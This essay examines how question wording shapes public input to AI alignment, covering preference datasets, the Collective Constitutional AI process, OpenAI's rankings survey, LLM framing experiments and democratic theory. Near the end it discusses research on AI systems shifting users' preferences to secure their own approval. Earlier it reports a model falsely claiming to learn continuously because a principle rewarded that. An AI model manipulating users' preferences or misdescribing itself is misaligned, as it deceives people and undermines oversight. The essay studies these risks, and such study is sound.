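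Until someone does that, the 13-point difference is weak evidence that unreliable people are lenient. It does show that a developer who filters annotators by this ratio will get a stricter AI system, and may not realise it. Whether it is fair to exclude inconsistent people is a separate question. Developers also couldn't easily screen out inconsistent annotators in advance, because age, education, politics and the other traits that Ghafouri and colleagues tested barely predicted the ratio.

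### Would a better model of noise be enough?

Ghafouri and colleagues consider the objection that developers already have the tools to handle these inconsistencies. A Bradley–Terry model can include extra terms for each annotator's habits and each item's peculiarities, and in principle these terms could account for any pattern in the inconsistencies.

They agree that these models exist but argue that the four classes need different treatment. A developer should discard or play down non-attitudes, ask more carefully where preferences are constructed, fix the task where it caused an artefact, and train on genuine preferences. They also argue that ordinary noise models are poorly suited to inconsistency that leans towards leniency.

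The point about different treatments is stronger than the point about leniency, which depends on the doubtful ratio. For harm scores, a term for each annotator's strictness could also correct for leniency. In the example with the vivid and dull answers, an 80/20 mix of wordings produced 62% support for A. Support would also be 62% if everyone read one wording, 40% of annotators guessed, and 70% of the rest firmly preferred A (0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 70%). The reward model would learn a difference of 0.49 in both cases. If the cause is guessing, the developer should raise the difference to 0.85, because the guesses only diluted a real majority. If the cause is the mix of wordings, raising the difference would exaggerate a majority that the mix created.

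A richer model can separate these cases if the dataset records which wording each annotator read. Add a term w for the push that a wording gives towards A:

P(A over B) = σ(r_A − r_B + w)

With w at 0.85 for "keep" and −0.85 for "throw out", the model fits the example exactly and gives A and B the same reward. But if everyone had read "keep", the data would fit equally well with a reward difference of 0.85 and no wording effect, or with no reward difference and a wording effect of 0.85. More data from that wording could not distinguish these explanations. Even with both wordings, the result depends on assuming that they have equal and opposite effects. If "keep" had no effect and "throw out" shifted choices against A by 1.69, the data would look the same, but A would be the better response.

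Extra terms therefore help only if the dataset includes varied wordings and some repeated items, which is much of what Ghafouri and colleagues ask for. They estimate that repeating 5% of the items would add $250 to a $5,000 annotation budget. They leave open whether filtering or weighting annotators by consistency would produce a better reward model.

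## Wording effects in collectively written AI rules

If a preference dataset records which wording each annotator read, a developer has some chance of separating people's preferences from the effects of the question. This is harder with a collective constitution, because participants usually see each proposed rule in a single wording and the organisers may then edit the rules that win. The public constitution that CIP and Anthropic produced in 2023 shows how much can change during this process, because both organisations documented their edits. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) describe the process in *Collective Constitutional AI*, and Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023) lists the team's judgement calls.

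### From a public statement to a training rule

The organisers recruited 1,002 American adults and told them that the results would become rules for training a chatbot. Participants used Polis, an open-source website, to write short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on each other's. The researchers supplied 21 "seed statements" as examples. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 votes each. The published average of 34 per person appears to be votes divided by statements. Moderators removed or reworded unsuitable statements, which left 275.

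One participant wrote "Never sexually harass". The moderators changed this to "The AI should never sexually harass users", which no longer covers harassment of anyone else. After the vote, the researchers rewrote it again for the constitution, as a principle for choosing the response "least likely to be viewed as sexual harassment by users". Suppose a user asks an assistant to write a lewd message to a colleague. Helping would break the participant's original rule, but it wouldn't clearly break either later version, because the message harasses the colleague rather than the user. Other principles in the constitution might still prevent it.

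The training method, Constitutional AI, required the last rewrite. A model compares two responses to a prompt and picks the one that better fits a written principle, and those picks become training data. Principles therefore usually begin "Choose the response that…". The researchers thought that "The AI should…" would be clearer to the public, so they collected statements in that form and converted them for training.

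| Step | Who chose the words | Did participants vote on the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Seed statements | Researchers | Yes |
| New statements | Participants | Yes, if moderators accepted them |
| Moderation | CIP | Apparently yes |
| Merging similar statements | Researchers | No |
| Rewriting as "Choose the response that…" | Researchers | No |

Moderation also affected wording when CIP removed duplicates. If two people submitted the same idea in different words and the moderators kept only one version, everyone else voted on that version.

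Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that the seed statements made a material difference, because only the earliest voters were especially likely to see them. But Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) warn in *Polis* that statements submitted early tend to collect more votes. At least nine of the 21 seeds survive, some almost word for word, in nine of the 75 principles in Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023). The researchers had adapted one of these, a principle on human rights, from Anthropic's existing constitution. The overlap shows that the researchers supplied some of the public constitution's wording, but not that the seeds changed its content, because participants might have proposed similar rules without any prompting.

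### How wording can keep a statement out

To choose among the 275 statements, the researchers used a score called **group-aware consensus**. Polis first sorts participants into groups that tend to vote alike, of which there were two in this case. The score is the product of each group's agreement rate:

score = (share of group 1 who agree) × (share of group 2 who agree)

Multiplying the groups' agreement rates protects smaller groups. A statement with 70% agreement in both groups scores 0.49, while one with 100% in one group and 40% in the other scores 0.40, although both average 70% across the two groups.

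A statement needed a score of about 0.723 to be included. If 90% of each group agrees with it, it scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and is included. If slightly harsher wording lowers agreement to 85% in each group, the score falls to 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225, just below the cutoff.

Wording effects of this size are plausible. For a statement with about 90% agreement, the average effect in McDonald and colleagues' pooled experiments would mean a gap of roughly 9 points between a favourable and an unfavourable wording, or 4 points after their correction for unpublished studies. The median score was 0.70, close to the cut-off, so small changes could have moved many statements across it.

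Chance could also have decided it. If all the votes were on the 275 statements, each statement received about 139 on average, or about 70 per group if the groups were equal in size. With 70 votes per group and 85% agreement in each, the score has a margin of error of about 0.10, so statements that scored 0.70 and 0.75 may have been equally popular.

Unclear wording can lower a rule's score as much as unpopular wording, because a "pass" counts against a rule just as a "disagree" does. If 80% of each group agrees with a confusingly worded rule, 15% passes and 5% disagrees, the rule scores 0.64 and fails, although supporters outnumber opponents 16 to 1.

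Wording also affects how many people see a statement. Polis shows some statements more often than others, using a formula that Small and colleagues give as:

priority = [A × (1 − P) × (1 + E) × (1 + 2^(3 − N/5))]²

Here A is the share of voters who agree, P the share who pass, N the number of votes so far, and E a measure of how well the statement separates people with different opinions. The last factor makes new statements more likely to appear. Because the formula squares the whole expression, a wording that raises agreement from 60% to 90% makes the statement 2.25 times as likely to appear, other things being equal. Participants tend to see statements that draw agreement, which may influence what they think of next and write themselves.

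Vague wording is the simplest way to win everyone's agreement. The constitution tells the model to choose the response that "has the most good qualities", the one that is "most worthwhile" and the one that is "most acceptable". Hardly anyone could object to these principles, but two people who agree that a response should be acceptable may disagree about every actual response. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that people can share a principle and still differ on how to apply it.

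An earlier Polis exercise shows the same pattern. In 2015, about 2,000 people in Taiwan discussed how to regulate the ride-hailing company Uber. Opponents of Uber tended to reject the claim that taxi drivers "have bad manners", but they didn't dispute that the taxi service could improve. The two sides disagreed about whether Uber was sufficiently regulated but agreed that fair regulation mattered. Small and colleagues describe these as topics that became divisive "when framed differently". They illustrate how a search for consensus favours the milder claim, which may leave the original dispute unresolved. They aren't framing reversals, though, because the statements in each pair differ in content.

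The researchers set the cut-off of 0.723 by matching the number of ideas in Anthropic's existing constitution. They found 95 distinct ideas in it, then took the highest-scoring public statements until they reached the same number. They did this mainly because they knew training worked with a constitution of about that length. If Anthropic's constitution had contained fewer ideas, public statements would have needed a higher score to be included.

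### What merging and rewriting changed

After selecting the statements, the researchers merged those that seemed to repeat an idea. Three people did this independently and settled their differences by discussion. They combined "AI should not encourage racism" with a statement against saying racist or sexist things and another against discrimination based on race or sexual preference. No one voted on the resulting principle, which opposes encouraging "racism or sexism", although none of the three statements mentioned encouraging sexism. Few voters would object to the change.

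A merged rule may have less support than any of its parts. Suppose 90% of each group agrees with each of three statements, and people accept the combination only if they accept all three. If the same people reject all three, 90% of each group accepts the combination and it scores 0.81. If a different 10% rejects each statement, only 70% accepts the combination and it scores 0.49, far below the cut-off. People who reject one of the statements about racism probably mostly reject the others too. It is riskier to assume such overlap for the principle that combines encouraging the common good, inspiring "robust peaceful dialogue" and helping communities flourish.

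Merging statements can also discard words that mattered to someone. The researchers treated "The AI should be fair" as part of "The AI must be fair and impartial". A person who thinks fairness sometimes requires taking the weaker party's side would accept the shorter statement but reject the longer one.

The team considered leaving the duplicates in. Repeated ideas carry more weight in training, so keeping them would, Anthropic notes, in some sense have reflected majority opinion better. But participants may have repeated an idea only because Polis hadn't shown them the earlier version, so the number of duplicates is a poor measure of an idea's importance. Anthropic says the team is unsure whether removing them was the right choice.

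Turning participants' statements into instructions changed some of them more than the researchers may have intended. Participants agreed that "The AI should never provide misinformation". The closest principle in the constitution is to choose the response that is "least intended to provide misinformation". A confident but unintentional false claim breaks the participants' rule but not this principle. Participants also agreed that "AI should only be used as a tool for good", which restricts the people who use AI, but the researchers merged it into a principle about choosing responses that are "oriented towards the good".

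Two conversations show how such changes might affect a model. The researchers trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same. They then wrote prompts designed to bring out differences between the two:

- **Learning.** One public principle favours the response that "most indicates learning from mistakes and improvement". When asked whether it could learn new things, the public model replied that it continuously learns and that more data makes it smarter. The other model answered that it doesn't learn from new experiences.
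- **Scary stories.** Another public principle favours the "least scary" response. When asked for a very scary story about death, the public model declined, while the other model began telling one.

The participants behind the first principle presumably wanted AI to get better over time. But when the principle is used to choose between responses, it favors those in which the model says it is improving, whether or not it is. The participants behind the second may have had a menacing chatbot in mind rather than ghost stories. Each example is a single response to a prompt that the researchers chose because they expected the models to differ, so the examples don't show how often this happens. The two constitutions also differ in both wording and content, so the examples can't separate the effects of the two.

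A cleaner test would train one model on the public's original statements and another on the rewritten principles. The team considered a template that would have made this easy, which asks for the response "most consistent with" a statement and inserts the statement unchanged. Anthropic says this would have reduced editorialising, but the team preferred to stay close to a style it knew would work in training.

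The organisers could also have asked participants to vote again on the finished text. With 75 principles, 1,000 people casting 30 votes each would have given each principle 400 votes, nearly three times as many as each statement received the first time.

### Agreeing with rules that conflict

Every item in the exercise was a statement to accept or reject, so acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content, could have inflated agreement. On the median statement, the gap between the shares who agreed and disagreed was 75 points. Huang and colleagues take the low level of division as a sign of common ground. Some of the agreement surely does reflect common ground, since few people want a disrespectful chatbot, but some may reflect acquiescence.

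The lowest score, 0.04, puts a rough limit on acquiescence. The score is the product of the two groups' agreement rates, so in at least one group, no more than about 20% of voters agreed with that statement. People who agree with everything would be among them, so they made up at most about a fifth of that group's voters. Acquiescence may still have been more common on statements that sounded reasonable. People who would never agree that "AI should be an ordained minister", one of the rejected proposals, might accept a plausible rule without much thought.

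Even so, acquiescence probably affected how popular the statements looked more than which ones were chosen. The researchers took the top-scoring statements up to a fixed number of ideas, so a tendency that raised every score by a similar amount would have left much the same statements at the top.

Some of the winning rules conflict. One favours the response most likely to "go along with the flow of conversation and questions without filter". Others favour the least harmful response and forbid advice on how to carry out unlawful acts. If a user asks how to get into a neighbour's locked house, the model cannot follow all of these rules.

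Each group's agreement rate for each winning statement must have been at least 72%, since otherwise the product could not have reached 0.723. If the people who voted on the "without filter" statement were similar to those who voted on a statement about harm, at least 44% of people would agree with both (72 + 72 − 100). These views may not be contradictory, since someone can want both openness and safety as general aims and expect the AI to balance them. But the votes don't show which aim should take priority when they conflict, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left such trade-offs to the model.

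Few participants will have judged both statements, since each voted on about 38 of the 275. If Polis had shown statements at random, about 19 of the 1,002 participants would have voted on any given pair.

Two of the rejected statements are closer to opposites. One would put the common good ahead of individual rights, and the other would put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. Neither won enough support across both groups. The organisers published the votes, so anyone can add the two agreement rates. If the total is above 100% and similar people voted on both, some people would accept either priority, depending on which statement they saw.

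The vote also included statements that differ in wording but mean almost the same thing. The negative "AI should not have bias" and the positive "The AI should be unbiased" both made it into the merged principles. This is mildly reassuring, but researchers selected statements before merging them, so a pair in which one wording succeeded and the other failed would not appear in the merged list. A proper check would require finding equivalent pairs among all 275 statements and comparing their scores.

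### Ranking responses instead of voting on rules

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Participants read prompts on subjects where people might reasonably disagree, ranked four possible responses to each, and explained their rankings. They didn't have to agree or disagree with any rule, and they didn't comment on the Model Spec, the document OpenAI publishes to describe how its models should behave.

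OpenAI compared the rankings with the Spec by having its model GPT-5 Thinking read the Spec and rank the same responses. People agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time. If OpenAI measured this by comparing responses two at a time, random rankings would have agreed 50% of the time.

The 80% figure measures agreement with one model's reading of the Spec. OpenAI points out that readers could interpret one sentence in the Spec, "The model should generally fulfill requests from any point on the opinion spectrum", in many ways. A disagreement might mean that the public rejects the rule or that the model misread it. Agreement is ambiguous too, because the model had already trained on data about human preferences and, even without the Spec, might have ranked the responses much as people did. OpenAI could test this by measuring how much agreement changes when the model is given no Spec,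 and then a reworded one.

Wording mattered again when OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed amendments. In one approach, a model wrote changes to the Spec and kept those that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. This method selects wording by its effect on one model, and OpenAI warns that another model could produce different results. In the other approach, a researcher wrote the changes, and a model judged whether participants' explanations supported them. OpenAI adopted some proposals after internal review but never showed the final proposals to the participants. It acknowledges that its interpretation may not perfectly match what they meant.

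As with the 2023 constitution, the public did not approve the final text of these rules. In 2023, people voted on statements that researchers later rewrote, and in 2025 they ranked responses from which OpenAI inferred rules.

The Model Spec has one protection against ambiguous wording. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that some rules come with a short prompt, a response that follows the rule and usually one that breaks it. For instance, the rule about assuming good intentions comes with a request for help planning a tobacco company. The good response provides a business plan, and the bad one first demands an ethical justification. Someone who misunderstood the rule could use the example to correct their mistake. Participants in the 2023 exercise had no such help, and Huang and colleagues suggest showing people examples of model behaviour in future.

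In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a much larger survey, which asked 51,993 Americans about their hopes and fears for AI and how governments should regulate it. The survey didn't ask them to write or choose rules for a model, but its results also depend on question format. The 64% reported as worrying about job losses include everyone who chose any of the top four points on a five-point scale. For hopes, respondents picked their top three from a list of 17, so they couldn't endorse every item. Anthropic cautions against comparing the two sets of figures.

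### How models respond to wording

Even if the public approved every word of a constitution, a model would still have to apply it. In *C3AI*, Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested how well different principles work. They gave a small language model, Llama-3-8B, 185 principles and 1,800 conversations in which people had already chosen the better of two responses. For each principle, the model picked the response that fitted it better. Its picks matched people's choices 57.8% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

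Positively framed principles, which describe what a response should contain, matched human choices more often than negatively framed ones, which describe what it should avoid. The odds ratio was 1.27, meaning the odds of a match were 27% higher. Kyrychenko and colleagues describe this as making a match 27% more likely, but the probability rises by less than that. If negative principles matched 55% of the time, their odds would be 55/45, or 1.22. Multiplying by 1.27 gives odds of 1.55, which is a probability of about 61%, an increase of about 6 percentage points.

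The gap between positive and negative principles may come from their content rather than their wording. The researchers illustrate the idea with "most reliable" and "least unreliable", but they didn't test each principle in both forms. They labelled existing principles as positive or negative, and these also differed in content. Among the worst performers were principles against giving medical advice, giving financial advice and forming a relationship with the user. Most conversations don't involve these subjects, so such a principle gives a model little basis for choosing between responses, and the model will match people's choices about half the time however the principle is worded.

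The researchers then trained one model on all 58 of Anthropic's principles and another on a subset, and found what looked like the opposite pattern. For each principle, another copy of Llama-3-8B judged whether a trained model's response fitted it better than the response of a model without this training. Eight of the ten principles on which the trained models did best were negative, and eight of the ten on which they did worst were positive. On a principle that responses should be friendly, the model trained on all 58 won only 25.7% of the comparisons.

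Content could also explain this result. The training and test conversations came from a dataset about avoiding harm, which includes many requests that a careful model would refuse. A refusal easily satisfies a principle against aggression but rarely seems friendly. To find out whether positive or negative wording works better, researchers would need to write every principle both ways and change nothing else.

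Other experiments have changed the description of a situation while trying to keep the facts the same. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) gave 82 models a choice between A and B. Anyone who chooses A survives, while those who choose B die unless enough others also choose B. One version told the model that it would survive if it chose A. The other described what would happen to everybody if a majority chose A or B. Models chose B in 4.3% of trials with the first version and 68.8% with the second.

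The size of the effect varied widely. Mistral's models never chose B under the first version and always chose it under the second, whereas DeepSeek's went from 25% to 35%. But both versions, like the disease problem, leave the reader to infer part of the outcome. The first omits that everyone lives if most people choose B, and the second only implies that A is always safe. Completing both descriptions might shrink the gap, as it did for DeKay's human participants.

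In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked three small open models to decide cases involving moral dilemmas, medical priorities, court disputes and conflicting personal obligations. They reworded each case to try to influence the decision. They also paraphrased each case without that aim, to provide a comparison that most such experiments lack. The table averages their results across the three models.

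| What the rewording emphasised | Decisions that changed | Decisions that changed after a plain paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Particular values | 41% | 20% |
| Short-term or long-term consequences | 30% | 20% |
| Vivid detail | 13% | 15% |

The overall rate of 28.6% overstates the effect of framing, because plain paraphrases changed about 18% of decisions. Vivid detail had no more effect than a paraphrase. Emphasising values had a clearer effect, but some of those rewordings may have changed the facts. In one example, the same online post becomes either "unsafe for people" or "a contested idea raising an open debate". A reader could reasonably think these describe different posts. The researchers also wrote the value-laden versions to push each model towards the option it had originally rejected, so the 41% rate for those versions is closer to a worst case than to the effect of an ordinary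 edit.

The paraphrase column may matter more to anyone drafting a constitution, because moderators and researchers who tidy up a statement are paraphrasing it and don't expect to change its effect. Some of the 18% may be random variation, although asking each model several times and taking its most common answer reduced this.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) present evidence in *Utility Engineering* that models have stable preferences. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. Larger models were more consistent across variations of the same comparison. They also rarely preferred one outcome to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. For the largest models, this circular pattern occurred in fewer than 1% of the sets of three that the researchers checked.

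A lack of circular preferences doesn't rule out framing effects. A model could rank all 500 outcomes without contradiction under one wording and produce a different, equally consistent ranking under another. Mazeika and colleagues also presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers, which averages out any tendency to favour the first option. Larger models may well be steadier than the small ones that Hwang and colleagues tested. But some GPT and Claude models reversed their choices in Wang and Zhang's experiment, so scale alone probably doesn't remove the problem.

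None of these experiments changes the wording of a rule while keeping the case fixed, as happens when researchers edit a constitution. Organisers could easily test this by giving a model the same pairs of responses twice, once with the public's original statement and once with the edited principle, and counting how often its choice changes. Repeating the run with the original statement would show how many changes to expect from chance. If the edit produces more changes than that, the organisers could show the affected pairs to people who voted for the statement and ask which response they had in mind.

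## Whether an answer that flips still has authority

With checks like these, an organiser can find out that an answer depends on its wording, but must still decide whether to follow it. Suppose the organiser is testing a principle for an AI assistant that elderly people use. One group reads "If a user seems confused, the assistant should alert the family", and 70% agree. Another group reads the same sentence with "report this to" in place of "alert", and 45% agree. The organiser then shows both versions to more people, who say the assistant would do the same thing under either. If a principle needs a majority, this one passes only in the first wording.

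A public answer has authority, in the sense that matters here, if a developer has reason to follow it because the public gave it, even when the developer would have chosen differently. A sceptic could argue that an answer that flips has none:

1. Public input has authority because it expresses what people prefer.
2. If equivalent wordings reverse people's answer, they have no preference on the question apart from its wording.
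3. The answer then expresses the choice of whoever wrote the question.
4. So the answer has no authority.

### Does authority come from preferences?

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, sees no clear reason to give preferences such authority. The argument concerns preferences people reveal through their behaviour, but most of it applies to survey answers too. People sometimes want things that harm them, or want to control what others do in private. People who have had few opportunities may come to want less than they are entitled to.

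Gabriel doubts that anyone could persuade the whole world of a single moral theory, and so looks for a fair way to choose principles that people with different values can accept. Human rights are one candidate, because people support them for different religious and philosophical reasons.

On a procedural account like this, an answer's authority comes from the fairness of the process behind it. Two neighbours who toss a coin for a parking space have reason to accept the result, even though it expresses nobody's preference. They wouldn't if one of them had brought a weighted coin. So an answer can flip under an equivalent wording and still have authority. But a survey is unfair in much the same way as a weighted coin if the developer alone picks the wording, knowing which answer it favours.

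Flips are a further problem for this account because Gabriel wants principles that people accept, and people hardly accept a principle if most of them would not agree to an equivalent wording of it. Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, stress the need to justify AI systems' operation to the people they affect. A developer could not easily justify the alert rule to an annoyed user by citing the 70% if the user also knew about the 45%. Frazier (2026), in *A New Research Agenda for AI Constitutionalism*, asks what gives any process the right to bind a private company, a question that even stable answers would not settle.

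Public input might instead matter as evidence. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, report that the philosopher Daniel Hausman denies that satisfying preferences makes a life go well. In his view, preferences are useful because people usually know a good deal about what is good for them. An answer can then depend on wording and still be informative, much as two badly calibrated thermometers can both track the temperature.

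Suppose that among people who would benefit from the alert rule, 80% agree with the "alert" wording and 60% with the "report" wording. Among people it would harm, 60% and 30% agree. If *q* is the share who would benefit, then:

- agreement with "alert" = 60% + 20% × *q*
- agreement with "report" = 30% + 30% × *q*

The observed 70% and 45% both give *q* = 50%, which means the rule would help half of the people and harm the other half. The two results support the same conclusion even though the public seemed to contradict itself.

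The organiser can only do this calculation, though, if they already know how the people who would benefit tend to answer, and in that case they have less need of a survey. Better evidence can also outweigh public input. If a trial showed that alerts harm confused users, an organiser who treats answers as evidence should drop the rule however many people support it. That may be sensible, but it means the public provides evidence without making the decision.

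### Settled on most things, undecided on a few

A respondent whose answer flips may still have preferences, so the sceptic is also too quick to infer that they have none. Suppose a respondent considers four things the assistant could do about a confused user: alert the family, advise only the user, ignore the confusion, or send the family every conversation. The respondent thinks that alerting the family and advising the user are both better than ignoring the confusion, and that sending every conversation is worst. That settles five of the six possible comparisons, and a new wording can flip only the sixth, between alerting the family and advising the user.

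These are incomplete preferences of the kind Sher and McKenzie used to explain Agamemnon's conflicting rankings. The sceptic is right that this respondent's answer can't settle whether to alert the family or advise the user. But a developer who ignored the confusion, or sent the family every conversation, would go against a view the respondent really holds.

In *Is “Popular Rule” Possible?*, the political scientist Bartels (2003) accepts that citizens have meaningful values and beliefs, but argues that these are too incomplete and incoherent to amount to preferences about policy. In surveys from 1984 to 1986, only 20–25% of Americans said that the country spent too little on "welfare", while 63–65% said that it spent too little on "assistance to the poor". Bartels finds similar inconsistency even on abortion, although most people have heard the arguments many times. In 1996, about 40% of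 respondents said that the law should "always" leave the decision to the woman. A year later, 39% of those same people favoured a ban on certain late-term abortions.

Bartels dismisses attempts to find a substantive difference between "welfare" and "assistance to the poor". That seems too quick, since a respondent could think of cash payments when reading one phrase and school meals when reading the other. The abortion answers aren't a framing reversal, because the later question concerned a particular kind of abortion that people may not have had in mind when they said "always". Someone could have a settled view on early abortions but not on late ones. Bartels's evidence shows large gaps in people's preferences, but it doesn't show that people have no preferences at all.

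### The search for a true preference

Some economists would tell the sceptic that people do have a true preference about the alert rule, and that their inconsistent answers are mistakes. These economists try to work out what a person would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Infante and colleagues, following Hausman, call this **preference purification**. To purify the public's answer, an organiser would have to find out which wording had misled people, then follow the answer to the other one.

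Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes, such as paying too much for electricity because the tariffs are confusing, when a cheaper supplier sells exactly the same product. Other cases have no such standard. In an experiment by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, students who had received a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to sell it, while students who could choose between a mug and money valued the mug at $3.12. The difference is hard to defend, but nothing about the mug shows which price is wrong. Similarly, "alert" may lead people to overlook a loss of privacy, or "report" may wrongly suggest that the user has misbehaved.

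Infante and colleagues take the objection further with a thought experiment. Joe, a cafeteria customer, chooses cake or fruit depending on which is more prominent on the counter. They imagine a "SuperReasoner" who has all of Joe's feelings but perfect knowledge, attention, reasoning and self-control. He knows how healthy the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake, yet he may find that neither is better overall. He still feels drawn to whichever is at the front, and Infante and colleagues can think of no principle of sound reasoning that he would break by taking it. Joe's choice might therefore still flip even if every error were removed from his thinking. They argue that economists who assume otherwise picture a rational agent trapped inside each person's psychology, and have no psychological evidence for one.

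Careful reflection can also remove an inconsistency without uncovering a hidden preference. The statistician Leonard Savage considered two problems:

| | Safer option | Riskier option |
|---|---|---|
| First problem | $500,000 for certain | 10% chance of $2.5 million, 89% chance of $500,000, 1% chance of nothing |
| Second problem | 11% chance of $500,000 | 10% chance of $2.5 million |

Savage preferred the safer option in the first problem and the riskier one in the second, which violated his own theory of rational choice. He then redescribed all four options as draws from the same 100 lottery tickets. In each problem, 89 of the tickets paid the same whichever option he took, so only the other 11 could matter. On those 11, both problems offered the same choice between a certain $500,000 and ten chances in 11 of $2.5 million. Savage found that he preferred the certain sum, so he reversed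 his answer to the second problem and called his original answer an error.

Infante and colleagues point out that Savage had consulted his feelings about a third description and trusted them more than his feelings about the first two. Nothing shows that this was the only correct way to resolve the conflict. His revised answer still deserves respect, because he knew about the conflict and settled it himself. An organiser who settled it for him could not claim the same authority.

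Some defenders of purification think it needs no inner agent. *The Econ within or the Econ above* bases it on structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, instead of procedural rationality, which concerns how the person reasons. This avoids the doubtful psychology of an inner agent. But consistency alone doesn't determine whether to accept the alert rule, since people would be consistent if they accepted it in both wordings or rejected it in both.

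*Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* distinguishes two principles economists use to infer people's welfare from their choices. One is consumer sovereignty, which defers to what people choose. The other is that what is good for a person should not vary with context. If a person's choices change with the wording, an analyst who keeps the first principle reaches a different conclusion about their welfare for each wording, and one who keeps the second has to overrule some of their choices.

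Infante and colleagues don't object to analysts tidying inconsistent data to fit a model, as long as the analysts don't claim to have found what people really want. Developers do this kind of tidying when they train a reward model to turn conflicting judgements into a single number.

### How far a questioner can push an answer

Even if most people have no settled view of the alert rule, their answers don't necessarily reflect the questioner's choice of wording. If people were randomly assigned a wording and the groups were large, the two results limit how many people the wording could have moved. At least 25% would switch, the gap between the 70% who agreed with "alert" and the 45% who agreed with "report". At most 85% would, if 55% agreed only with "alert" and another 30% agreed only with "report". So between 15% and 75% of people would give the same answer to both wordings.

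Some groups may not change their answers when the wording changes. In *A Dirty Word or a Dirty World?*, Hardisty, Johnson and Weber had 898 Americans choose between products that were identical except that one included a charge for its carbon emissions. Whether the charge was called a tax or an offset affected the preferences of Republicans and Independents but not those of Democrats. Wordings also differ in how much they influence people. In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies*, Chong and Druckman (2007) ran experiments on urban growth and on an extremist group's right to hold a rally, and found that a frame's influence depended more on its qualities than on how often people encountered it.

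Someone can also influence an answer without expressing their own views through it. A researcher who writes "report" because it sounds more formal may lower support for the rule without meaning to. Druckman (2001) identifies two conjectures behind the view that framing effects show citizens to be incompetent, one of which is that elites often use framing to manipulate people. But a survey result can depend on wording even when nobody is trying to manipulate the respondents.

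None of this justifies relying on the majority for the alert rule, because wording can move support from one side of 50% to the other. It would justify relying on the majority for a rule that won 90% in one wording and 75% in the other, because the choice of wording would affect the size of that majority but not which side won.

### Democracy with unsettled opinions

Voters in referendums also answer questions that someone else has worded. In 1997, Houston voted on whether to end affirmative action in city contracting and hiring. Polls suggested that voters would approve a ban on discrimination and "preferential treatment". After a fierce debate, the city council instead asked them whether to ban affirmative action, and they voted against it by 55% to 45%. According to a *New York Times* report that Bartels quotes, either wording would have had the same legal effect.

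Bartels argues that nobody can defend one of these wordings as a better reflection of voters' preferences, because framing effects put the existence of those preferences in doubt. Democratic theorists therefore need some other moral ground for choosing between wordings. Without one, Bartels suggests, people may have to give up popular rule and settle for a popular veto, an occasional and unreliable power to reject what leaders do.

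In *Framing Democracy* (2012), the philosopher Jamie Terence Kelly asks which theories of democracy framing threatens most. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Kelly's answer is theories that value democracy because it leads to correct decisions, since framing can distract citizens from the reasons that matter. Theories that merely count preferences are safer, but they give people less reason to want democracy. The Houston vote casts doubt on how safe they are. If each wording would have produced a different majority, someone who only counts preferences has two opposite results and no way to choose between them.

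The reviewer objects that framing a question a certain way can be wrong even when it hides no correct answer. The framing may discourage people from reasoning for themselves, or reflect unequal power over which questions they face.

Kelly doubts that anyone can reliably identify the frames that lead to good decisions, and so recommends competition between frames, through independent media and several political parties. Houston had some of this competition, since the two sides fought over the wording in public and opponents of affirmative action challenged it in court. When a developer words a principle for a survey, there is usually no opposing party to propose different wording and no court to hear a complaint.

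In *Toward a Mobilization Conception of Democratic Representation*, Disch (2011) blames researchers' expectations rather than any failing in mass politics. Researchers expect representatives to respond to preferences that people already have, then find that those preferences depend on context. Disch proposes instead that representatives partly form the opinions they represent, and judges legitimacy by reflexivity, which is roughly how well the whole system draws out objections from the people it represents.

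On this account, a developer who writes "alert" is doing what representatives always do. The developer must then make sure that people who would have rejected "report" can object, and that their objections can change the rule. It is hard to distinguish forming opinions from manipulating them, since a developer could answer every objection by finding a softer word.

### When an AI system shapes its own approval

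An AI system that people use every day can influence their opinions far more than a survey question can. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that asking people about their preferences affects how those preferences form, so alignment must cover a system's influence on what people want. A developer who checks only whether a system satisfies people's stated preferences cannot tell whether the system has changed those preferences to make them easier to satisfy.

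In standard reinforcement learning, a fixed reward stands for what people want. Kanwal and Tran treat preferences as something that changes:

(x_{t+1}, θ_{t+1}, b_{t+1}) ~ P(· | x_t, θ_t, b_t, a_t, m_t)

Here x is the state of the world, θ the person's preferences, b the person's beliefs, a the system's action, and m how the system presents information, frames options and asks for input. In the formula, all five together determine the probabilities of the next state of the world and of the person's next preferences and beliefs. Wording is part of m, so it can change the person's later preferences as well as their current answer.

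Suppose the developer adopts the alert rule, and the assistant always tells users that it may "alert" their families. After a few years, people might be so used to this that 80% agree with the rule in either wording. The answer would no longer flip, partly because the assistant had taught people to describe its behaviour in one way. An organiser who treated the consistent answers as proof of authority would be counting the assistant's influence as public consent.

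Kanwal and Tran would limit how far a system may change people. One limit is reflective endorsement, which requires that people not regret what happened when they look back on it. This alone would allow a system to talk people into approving, so Kanwal and Tran also want protection against manipulation. Within these limits, they want the system to promote a person's "true experienced well-being", which they acknowledge nobody can observe directly. This raises a problem similar to the one with purification, because someone has to estimate a hidden quantity from answers that the system may have influenced.

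### What to do with a principle that flips

The accounts lead to different next steps for the alert rule.

| Account | What the organiser would do |
|---|---|
| Sceptical argument | Ignore both results. The developer decides and doesn't claim public support. |
| Procedural | Have supporters and opponents of the rule agree on a wording, then hold a new vote and follow it. |
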